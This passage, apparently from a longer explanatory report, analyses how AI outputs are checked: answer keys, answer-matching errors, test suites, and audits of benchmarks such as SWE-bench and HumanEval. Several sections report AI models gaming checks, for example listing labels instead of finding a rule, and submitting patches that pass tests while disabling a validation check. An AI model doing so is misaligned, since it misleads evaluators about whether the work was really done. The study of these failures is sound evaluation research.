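The two studies also used different candidate answers. In *Mind the Gap*, the models judged their own answers, so any wrong ones were errors they were already prone to make. *The Future of Facts* supplied the candidates, so the right answer was available even when the model couldn't have produced it. A model may therefore recognise facts that it can't recall and still gain nothing from checking its own answers.

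Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On average, GPT 5.4 stated 45% of these facts correctly and judged 73% of the candidates correctly. As with the proofs, part of this difference would appear even if the model had no ability to check. Half of the candidates were right, so a model that knew 45% of the facts and guessed the rest would judge 72.5% correctly (45% plus half of the remaining 55%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 65% of the facts correctly, the same calculation gives 82.5%, and its actual score was 83%. Guessing is therefore enough to explain the gap when results are averaged over all three kinds of fact. The researchers' main measure of checking corrects for this by subtracting the score that a guesser would get.

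A real gap appears for facts that the models have seen a moderate number of times, such as basketball scores from around 2013. GPT 5.4 stated half of these scores correctly, accepted 80% of the right candidates and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. It therefore judged 84% of candidates correctly, compared with the 75% expected if it knew half the scores and guessed on the rest. Each of the three measured figures has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

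Suppose two friends, Alice and Bob, disagree about the score of a game from that period, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it gives the right one about half the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if they instead ask it to judge each claim separately, it will accept only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. But this works only because Alice already has the right score. If both friends were wrong, the model could at best reject both claims, and they would still have to find the score elsewhere.

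## Answer keys

An answer key is a stored correct answer that a checker compares with candidate answers. If Alice and Bob had the league's record of the game, they could settle their argument by reading two numbers, without asking a language model. With a key, the checker only has to decide whether a candidate matches the stored answer, which is usually much easier than deciding whether it is correct. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post about training AI models, calls the key "privileged information", meaning that the checker has it but couldn't have produced it from the problem and the candidate.

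Comparing an answer with the key takes a second because someone already spent minutes, hours or days solving the problem.

### Three ways to make a key

The most direct way to make an answer key is for an expert to solve the problem once. This can take a long time for very hard mathematics problems like those in FrontierMath, which are stored with their answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a researcher in the right branch of mathematics needs several hours to solve a typical problem and several days for the hardest ones. An author who builds a problem from their own research may need less time, but anyone who wants to check the key independently has to do most of that work again.

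Even a question that needs no advanced knowledge can take a lot of work to answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAKEQA*, collected 1,007 questions about Wikipedia and American government data. One asks which elementary school with very small classes, in the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, had the fewest violent incidents. The annotator looked up the neighbourhoods, then their schools, the class sizes and the incident records. Each step was a small question that depended on the answer to the one before, and the annotator then merged them into one. The questions draw on 13 documents on average. At least four people reviewed each question, and one of them had to confirm that the evidence allows only one answer. The answer to the Brooklyn question is the name of a school, which a checker can compare with a proposed answer in a second.

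A program can also produce problems together with their answers. It might pick two 900-digit numbers, ask for their sum and store the answer, or put new names and prices into a story about shopping and calculate the bill. Once written, the program can produce any number of questions. But it has to be able to solve the problems itself, and a bug can put wrong answers throughout the key.

The third way is to start from the answer and build the question around it. A teacher who wants a quadratic equation with the solutions 3 and −5 can multiply out (x − 3)(x + 5) and ask the class to solve x² + 2x − 15 = 0. Whoever writes the question doesn't have to solve it, so it can be far too hard for them to solve. For example, they can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors.

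BrowseComp's web research questions were built this way. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) summarises the procedure. A question writer picks a person, place or thing, collects properties that together identify it, and asks for the thing that has all of them. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. Someone who starts from the series can collect these facts by reading about its cast, but a solver doesn't know whose biography to read. To make sure the 1,266 questions were hard, the question writers confirmed that another person couldn't answer them within ten minutes and that several AI systems of the time failed too. The difference in starting points also explains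 why the models in the deep-search study needed more tool calls to find an answer than to check one.

AI models can write such questions as well. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BROWSECOMP*, gave a model Korean web pages and had it construct a question backwards from each page. They kept a question only if it passed three tests:

- A direct web search didn't reveal the answer.
- A model that had the page could find the answer in it.
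- Two other models, which could search the web but didn't have the page, both failed.

Only 100 of 268 questions passed. Most of the others failed because a search showed the answer straight away.

### When another answer also fits

Starting from the answer is safe for the quadratic equation, because algebra guarantees that 3 and −5 are its only solutions. A number also has only one set of prime factors. BrowseComp's questions have no such guarantee. Someone who writes a question starting from a television series knows that the series fits the clues, but not whether another one does too. Finding out would mean searching through the other series, which is the work this method was supposed to avoid.

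An author can estimate roughly how many clues are needed. Suppose the answer could be any of 5,000 series, each clue fits one series in 20, and the clues are independent. With three clues, the expected number of other series that fit is 5,000/20³, or about 0.6, and the chance that at least one does is about 46%. A fourth clue reduces this chance to about 3%.

Lee and colleagues required the 300 human-written questions in their test to involve at least four steps or conditions. Whenever a model gave a definite answer that differed from the key, they checked by hand whether that answer was also correct. This is sensible, but it can only find rival answers that some model has proposed. The second test for the machine-written questions doesn't help with this, because a model looking for the answer in a given page doesn't check other pages for rival answers.

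A rival answer causes a false reject only if the checker insists on the stored answer. MacIver, in *Generating provably solvable instances for testing solvers*, avoids this problem. He wants to test programs that solve SAT puzzles, the ones with on/off switches and a list of rules, and in particular to catch programs that wrongly report that a puzzle has no solution. His generator first picks a random setting of the switches, and then writes rules that each contain at least one part which this setting makes true. For example, it might pick A off, B on and C on, and write these rules:

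1. A on, or B on
2. A off, or C off
3. B off, or C on

The chosen setting obeys all three rules, but so does the opposite setting, with A on, B off and C off. A checker that compared this second solution with the stored one would reject it. MacIver's test checks solutions against the rules instead, so it accepts either one. He needs the stored setting only to guarantee that a solution exists.

MacIver does something similar for programs that try to pack as much weight as possible into a bag with a weight limit. The generator picks items that fit, then adds others to the list. The program must then pack at least as much weight as the original items. Neither method covers puzzles without a solution. For those, he has no better suggestion than using a second solver.

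Some questions have many right answers. For Wei's "Name a Dutch soccer player", a checker can use a list of famous Dutch players to accept a name, but not to reject one. An unlisted name could belong to an obscure Dutch player, a Brazilian or nobody at all. Rejecting every unlisted name would exclude many real Dutch players, and accepting them all would let any answer pass, so the only safe verdict is "unknown". A question writer could avoid this problem by asking for someone who has played for the Dutch national team, because the football association has a complete list of those players.

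### Comparing a candidate with the key

People can write the same correct answer in several ways. For example, 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are all correct for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. A checker that compares answers character by character with the key "1/2" accepts only the first. Developers therefore usually split the comparison into several steps.

The first step is to extract the answer from the response. If a language model's response ends with "The probability is 1/2, so expect 5 heads in 10 tosses," a program that takes the last number would get 10 instead of 1/2. Developers try to prevent this by asking the model to mark its final answer, for example by putting it in a box. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. FrontierMath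 largely avoids this step by requiring the solver to submit a short Python function that returns the answer as a specified type of object, such as a whole number.

Next, the program *normalises* both answers, or rewrites them in a standard form. It might remove spaces or replace different symbols for the same thing with one symbol. *TinyV* (2025) lists right answers that a checker can reject if it doesn't do this well, such as "f(x)=2x" where the key had spaces around the equals sign, and an interval ending in ∞ where the key had +∞. Percentages are harder. A program that simply deletes the percent sign turns 50% into 50, which isn't equal to 1/2. If the program allows for this by also accepting 100 times the key, it will accept 50 as the probability that a coin lands heads.

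The third step is to test whether the two answers are mathematically equal. A program can read both as formulas, subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. This works for 1/2 and 0.5, and for √2/2 and 1/√2. If solvers may round their answers, the program has to allow small differences, which can lead it to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more, as would happen if it treated numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal. If the right answer to a counting problem is 20,160, such a checker would also accept 20,161.

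Here is how some answers would fare against the key "1/2":

| Candidate | Same characters | Same without spaces | Equal within 0.01% | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 50% | no | no | only if the program handles % | yes |
| 0.50001 | no | no | yes | no |
| one in two | no | no | no | yes |

No program can test equality for all formulas. Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968 for formulas built from a few ordinary functions, such as sines and exponentials. Equality can also be hard to establish in practice. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, give an example from Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad problems. The key and the answer from the AI model GPT-5 were the two sides of this equation, where the brackets on the right mean rounding up:

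$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1) = \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil$$

For n = 4, the left side is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the right side is 20/3 rounded up, which is also 7. But checking the answer requires knowing whether the two sides agree for every n. Two mathematicians worked with several AI models to confirm that they do. In this case, comparing the answer with the key was itself a small mathematics problem.

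Finally, a developer can ask an AI model whether the two answers mean the same thing. The model can also read the question, which helps it recognize equivalent answers that rules tend to miss. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

### How often the comparison goes wrong

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular programs on a strong reasoning model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. In general science, one of the programs rejected more than half of the right answers. The programs also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, because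 stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a much higher rate of false rejects for questions from many subjects. It used 50,000 answers that another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had judged to be right. A program based on math-verify, which did poorly on text answers in VerifyBench, accepted only 22.2% of them, while a model trained to compare answers accepted 78.7%. The program did worst with lists and text, and could fail on multiple-choice questions if the solver wrote out the chosen option instead of its letter. Gemini may have misjudged some of the answers, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

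A checking program's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote answer keys in mathematically equivalent forms and gave them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these correct answers. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

AI models used as checkers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with an AI model on 500 answers to MATH problems. The rule-based checker made 52 false rejects and no false accepts, while the AI model made 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts. One answer the rule-based checker rejected was 0.028672, which equals the key, 448/15625. Some models even accept responses that contain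 no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the response was only a punctuation mark, such as a colon, or a stock phrase for starting a line of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

A more capable model can do much better. Ballon and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with Omni-Judge, a model that the Omni-MATH team had trained to compare answers with the key. Two mathematicians examined 100 cases in which the two models disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor the key was faulty. Its usual mistake was failing to recognise that two answers were equal, in one case a fraction and its simplified form. The mathematicians didn't look for cases in which both models made the same mistake, so GPT-5 mini's error rate is unknown.

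Changing the checker also changed which solver ranked first, with Gemini 3 Pro moving to the top when GPT-5 mini did the checking. On the easiest quarter of the problems, changing the checker moved a solver's score by at most about 3 percentage points, but on the hardest quarter it moved one score by 12 points. The larger change matters because hard problems are the ones researchers most need for comparing strong solvers.

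Huang and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with a program comparing the answers first and an AI model checking only those the program rejects. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are right. At the average rate they found, the program accepts 516 of them, leaving 84 right answers among 484 rejected ones. On rejected answers like these, the best model in their tests recognised 86% of the right ones, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. It would therefore recover about 72 right answers and let through 8 wrong ones. Together, the program and the model would accept 588 of the 600 right answers, and the model would have to read fewer than half of all the answers. With a small model not trained for checking, they measured a smaller gain of about 3 percentage points in the share of right answers accepted.

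### Guesses and bad arguments

Comparing a solver's answer with the key doesn't show whether the solver worked it out or guessed. A random guess matches the key one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options, and one time in a thousand on an AIME question, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Answers that are easy to guess are a particular problem on hard tests, where lucky guesses can outnumber the answers a model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1% of the questions and guesses the rest. On a test with four options per question, it scores 25.75%, and only about one in 26 of its right answers comes from knowledge. If the answers are integers from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, it scores about 1.1%, and about ten in eleven of its right answers come from knowledge. The larger range helps less if the solver can rule out some answers. A student who works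 out that an AIME answer is a multiple of 12 below 500 has only 42 numbers left to choose from.

A solver can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happens by grading both the answers and the reasoning on primary school word problems. In the best earlier results, 14.0% of the solutions with a right final answer contained a mistake in the reasoning. The researchers' best system reduced this to 3.4%. So for easy problems like these, a right answer is fairly good evidence of sound reasoning, but a teacher who wants to know whether a student understood the method still has to read the working.

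A solver may also skip the reasoning that the question was meant to test. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which a model has to find a rule that explains the labels of some examples. The checker tests only whether the response produces the right labels. Models trained with such a checker sometimes listed the label of each example instead of finding a rule, and one of them did so in up to 74% of hard tasks.

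An answer key is least useful when a problem asks for an argument rather than a final answer. Omni-MATH contains 115 problems that ask for a proof, and their stored answers are typically short statements such as "Yes, proven". In an example from Ballon and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote that a claim was true and supplied a proof, but the checker, Omni-Judge, rejected the response because "True" didn't match the stored wording. A solver who copied that wording without proving anything would presumably have passed.

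Problem writers can ask for a number instead of a proof, but this limits what they can test. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on its writer's experience of helping to select problems for competitions with numerical answers. He found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative, and had heard the same from others. He thinks the main idea behind an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, so most of the difficulty is in calculating correctly within the time limit.

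### Errors in the key

When the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects right answers and accepts any answer that repeats the key's mistake. Matching answers to the key more carefully doesn't fix this.

Ballon and colleagues came across such errors by accident. In 11 of the 100 disagreements that the mathematicians examined, the stored answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) and (43, 9) also work. For (9, 2), mn − 1 is 17, which divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 gave a formula that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini rejected it because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for the wrong reasons. Testing (9, 2) is enough to show that the key is incomplete and takes far less work than solving the problem, but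 a checker that only compares answers never does this test.

Checkers are more likely to disagree where the key is faulty, so eleven in 100 is not a reliable estimate of how many of Omni-MATH's keys are wrong. Audits of whole collections give a better one.

The largest recent audit concerns FrontierMath. Some errors had been reported earlier. According to a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the first of the public example problems contained a formula that made no sense, which the problem's author confirmed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported a fault in the grading of one problem and a mistake in the statement of another. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. For the corrected version,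 released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some of these changes were made because of faults in problem statements or grading rather than wrong answers.

Answer keys written by experts can be hard to check. A reviewer who doubts the answer to a FrontierMath problem may need days to solve it again, and few people are able to. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, didn't have to verify a question writer's reasoning in full if it would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the stored answers to about 29% of the text-only ones (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*,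 2025). The exam's organisers later had experts review a sample of questions from biology, chemistry and health, and reported disagreement with about 18% of the answers. The difference between the two figures suggests that experts can't easily agree even on which answers are wrong.

Errors in the key matter more as solvers improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a solver gets 95% of the questions right. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker will reject about 50 because the solver was wrong and another 47 or 48 because the key was wrong, so nearly half of the rejections are false. If the solver gets only 20% right, about 10 of 810 rejections are false. Researchers can therefore find errors in the key by rechecking the questions that a strong solver seems to get wrong. Gupta and Joshi mention a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as examples of mistakes.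 Of these, 16.4% turned out to be right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

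## Test suites

An answer key works best when a problem has one right answer and few ways to write it. Two correct programs for the same problem can have hardly a line in common, so a checker that compared candidates with a stored program would reject almost every correct one. Programmers instead run the candidate on a *test suite*, a set of inputs with expected results or required properties. The candidate passes if it gives an acceptable result for every input.

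A computer can often run hundreds of tests in seconds, but the tests cover only a sample of the inputs the program could receive, as in the search for security holes.

### How many wrong programs survive

Suppose a program has to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the programmer forgets the exception, the program will be wrong about three years in every 400, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900. If a tester picks eight years at random, the chance that all eight miss the mistake is (397/400)^8, or about 94%.

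In general, a program that is wrong on a share p of all inputs gives the right result on a random input with probability 1 − p. The chance that it survives k independent random tests is therefore

$$(1-p)^k$$

Bringing this chance below 1% takes more than ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p) tests, which is roughly 4.6/p when p is small. An error ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find.

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Survives 8 tests | Survives 100 tests | Tests needed to bring survival below 1% |
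|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 1% | 92% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 4,603 |

The survival chance is the false accept rate for one kind of wrong program. As with any checker, a pass is weaker evidence that a program is right when most candidates are wrong. If half of the candidates are right and the rest fail on 1% of inputs, about 73% of those that pass 100 tests are right. If only one candidate in ten is right, that drops to about 23%.

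Repeated attempts make it more likely that a test suite will accept a wrong program. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests. But if a solver submits 100 different programs like this, each with its own random tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected early systems that repaired programs by trying many changes. In one study of two such systems, wrong changes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems try more kinds of change could even lead them to find fewer correct repairs, because they stopped at an early candidate that passed.

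### Why real tests aren't random draws

People usually choose tests deliberately, so a small suite can be much better than the formula suggests. A tester who knows the leap year rule will try 1900 and find the mistake with one test, while testing 100 random years would miss it 47% of the time.

A suite can also be worse than random tests if its tests resemble each other. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, in ascending order and without repeats. Its program sorted the numbers correctly but then converted them to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. Python happens to list sets of very small numbers in ascending order, so the program still returned 2, 3, 4 when a test required it. When both lists contained 6, 8 and 1, it returned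 them in the wrong order. The existing suite missed the mistake, which a few tests with larger random numbers would probably have revealed.

The share p also depends on which inputs matter. The faulty leap year program is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so it may never cause a problem for a website that asks for users' birthdays. But if an attacker chooses the inputs, even a tiny share of bad ones can be too much.

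Finally, the formula assumes that nobody has fitted the program to the tests. A programmer who can see the tests may keep changing the program until it passes them, and passing is then weak evidence that the program works on other inputs. Wu and colleagues cite a study that found this kind of overfitting in both novice programmers' work and automatic repairs. AI models can also learn to pass tests without doing the task. A tester can reduce the problem by keeping some tests hidden until the solver has submitted a final program.

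### Building a test suite

HumanEval shows what goes into a good test suite, partly because Liu and colleagues later built a system called EvalPlus to add more tests to it. OpenAI released the original in 2021 with 164 short programming problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

**Choosing inputs.** For each problem, EvalPlus gave ChatGPT a reference solution (a trusted program that solves the problem) and some existing tests, and asked for inputs that would be difficult to handle. This produced about 30 inputs per problem. A simpler program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.

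Some of these inputs may be invalid. If a problem defines a function only for positive numbers, one correct program might return 0 for −3 while another stops with an error, so a test with −3 would reject one of them. To prevent this, the researchers wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, such as "n must be greater than 0", and discarded inputs that didn't meet them.

**Obtaining expected results.** EvalPlus runs the reference solution on each input and compares its result with the candidate's. This makes it easy to add thousands of tests, but a mistake in the reference solution produces wrong expected results, like an error in an answer key. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions. Three were only slow, but others gave wrong results. One date validator rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st in every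 month, instead of only in months with 30 days. None of the original tests revealed this. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

Testers do not need a reference solution if they can state the properties of a correct result. For a program that sorts a list, the result must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Testers must check both properties, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. Properties are especially useful when an input has several correct results, as with MacIver's puzzles with more than one solution.

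**Trying known wrong programs.** A test suite that has never rejected a program may be unable to reject any. In *mutation testing*, testers make copies of a correct program, each with one small fault, such as "<" changed to "≤", and count how many the suite rejects. A less demanding measure is *coverage*, the share of the program's code that the tests run. As Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a line of code without checking what the line did.

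To compare these measures, Liu and colleagues picked small sets of tests that each matched the full EvalPlus suite in one respect, such as running the same branches of the code, and graded GPT-4's programs with each set. A lower score for GPT-4 means the tests found more mistakes.

| Tests | Average number per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected to run the same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
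| Selected to catch the same deliberate faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Selected for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All EvalPlus tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Choosing tests that had caught other models' wrong programs worked better than any other single criterion. Fewer than 14 such tests per problem found most of the mistakes that 764 tests found. Most of the 764 were therefore redundant, although the researchers had to create and run them all to learn which ones to keep.

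**Trying different correct programs.** The suite must also accept correct programs that work differently from the reference solution. This is fairly easy for HumanEval, because most of its functions have only one correct result for each valid input. It is much harder for changes to large programs, where a programmer can choose names, error messages and which part of the code to change.

The software that runs the tests can fail too. Wu and colleagues mention a system that tried to repair the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The modified interpreter helped judge its own tests, so a fault in it could affect both a test's result and the verdict on that result.

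### What 80 times as many tests found

EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's test suite about 80-fold, based on Liu and colleagues' count of the original tests, which is a little higher than OpenAI's. Of GPT-4's 164 programs, 145 passed the original tests, and 20 of those failed the larger suite. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%.

The models' ranking also changed. On the original tests, ChatGPT scored the same as WizardCoder-CodeLlama and slightly better than Phind-CodeLlama, both open models. On the larger suite, both open models beat ChatGPT. Because the models' scores fell by different amounts, the original tests were not good enough to compare them.

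These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the larger suite. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how the wording of a request affects the code models write.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the solver a project's code and an *issue*, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and the solver has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The checker then runs tests that failed on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. It also reruns tests that the original code passed, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699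 of the tasks and published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

The developers who fixed the issues wrote the tests to check their own patches, and the makers of such benchmarks generally adopt the tests unchanged, as *Probe to Generate* (2026) points out. In one of its examples, the issue concerns a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change. The developers' tests check only the first function, so a patch that leaves the second one broken still passes.

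The number of incorrect patches found to pass a benchmark's tests depends on how thoroughly researchers check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches by three AI systems that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

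Wang and colleagues then had an AI model write new tests for each patch, to find inputs on which that patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. They ran each test 20 times with both patches to exclude tests with unstable results. They found differences for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain, often because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question.

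One of the wrong patches was for sympy, a program for mathematics. In a certain mode, sympy failed to create a point with coordinates 1 and 2 and gave an error that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed. The AI system's patch switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. Sympy could then create the point, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it was supposed to reject.

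Wang and colleagues combined the results of the two searches and estimated that 11% of the patches that passed were wrong, which would have inflated the systems' scores by about 6 percentage points. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as right. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%, so the uncertainty about what the issues require matters more than the sampling error.

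*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) went further by adding tests to the benchmark. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code that each developer patch affects. Then, in a form of mutation testing with more realistic mistakes, it wrote wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and the average score fell by 14.6 points. An earlier project that added tests without using deliberately wrong patches had rejected 105 of the same patches.

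Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They suspect that training models to pass tests encourages such shallow fixes. But some rejections are less convincing than others. In their main example, the issue is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches work if the password is text but fail if someone has entered it as a number. The developers' patch handles both, but there is nothing about numbers in the issue, at least as the paper summarizes it. Whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on how much a programmer should infer from a short description.

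### What maintainers think of patches that pass

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which patches to accept, may reject a patch that resolves an issue, for example because it is hard to read. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches were for 95 issues and came from five AI models dating from 2024 and 2025.

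Maintainers can be inconsistent or disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR adjusted the AI models' scores by dividing their acceptance rates by this figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of these patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. A test suite that checks only behaviour can't detect those last two faults, so the patches that worked are false accepts only if "correct" means "ready to use".

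The gap probably overstates how much worse the AI models were than people at producing usable patches. Human developers normally revise their work after getting comments, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems, and newer models may do better anyway. But the maintainers' verdict is more relevant to someone who wants to know how many patches they could accept without further work.

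### Tests that reject right work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%).

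In 49 of the problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One issue is a request that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs use the type information in the code. The developers solved this with a new function called `get_annotation`, which their tests load by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

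In another 26 problems, the tests checked things that the description didn't ask for. In one case, developers had fixed three issues with the same patch. The benchmark gives the solver only one of the three descriptions but runs the tests for all three. Models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

Remembering a project can also help a model pass tests like these. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and OpenAI found signs that every leading model it examined had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's later release notes. An equally skilled programmer who hadn't read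 those notes would probably have failed.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a model keeps failing are more likely to have unfair tests. But even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

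METR found much less evidence of wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small, and METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a correct patch, whereas OpenAI's reviewers judged whether the tests could reject one. An unfair test doesn't change the verdict if the model's patch is wrong anyway.

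OpenAI advised other developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported problems with that benchmark too. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from the AI model Claude, and found that the most common fault was tests that checked too little. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation but no email address, but its tests always supply an email address. Another task's tests require a wrong result. The function should return "true" when a value is absent from a list, but the tests require "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a correct program fails.

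OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these in detail and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. A separate review, in which five programmers assessed each of these tasks independently of the agents' verdicts, found 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the public tasks, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% are broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the real share could be higher.

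Some models scored above 70% even though 30% of the tasks were broken, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason is that tasks with tests that accept incomplete work also counted as broken. The programmers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed or remembered details that the descriptions left out. A score on such a benchmark can be too high or too low, depending on which faults affect the model more. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

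### Why adding tests can increase false rejects

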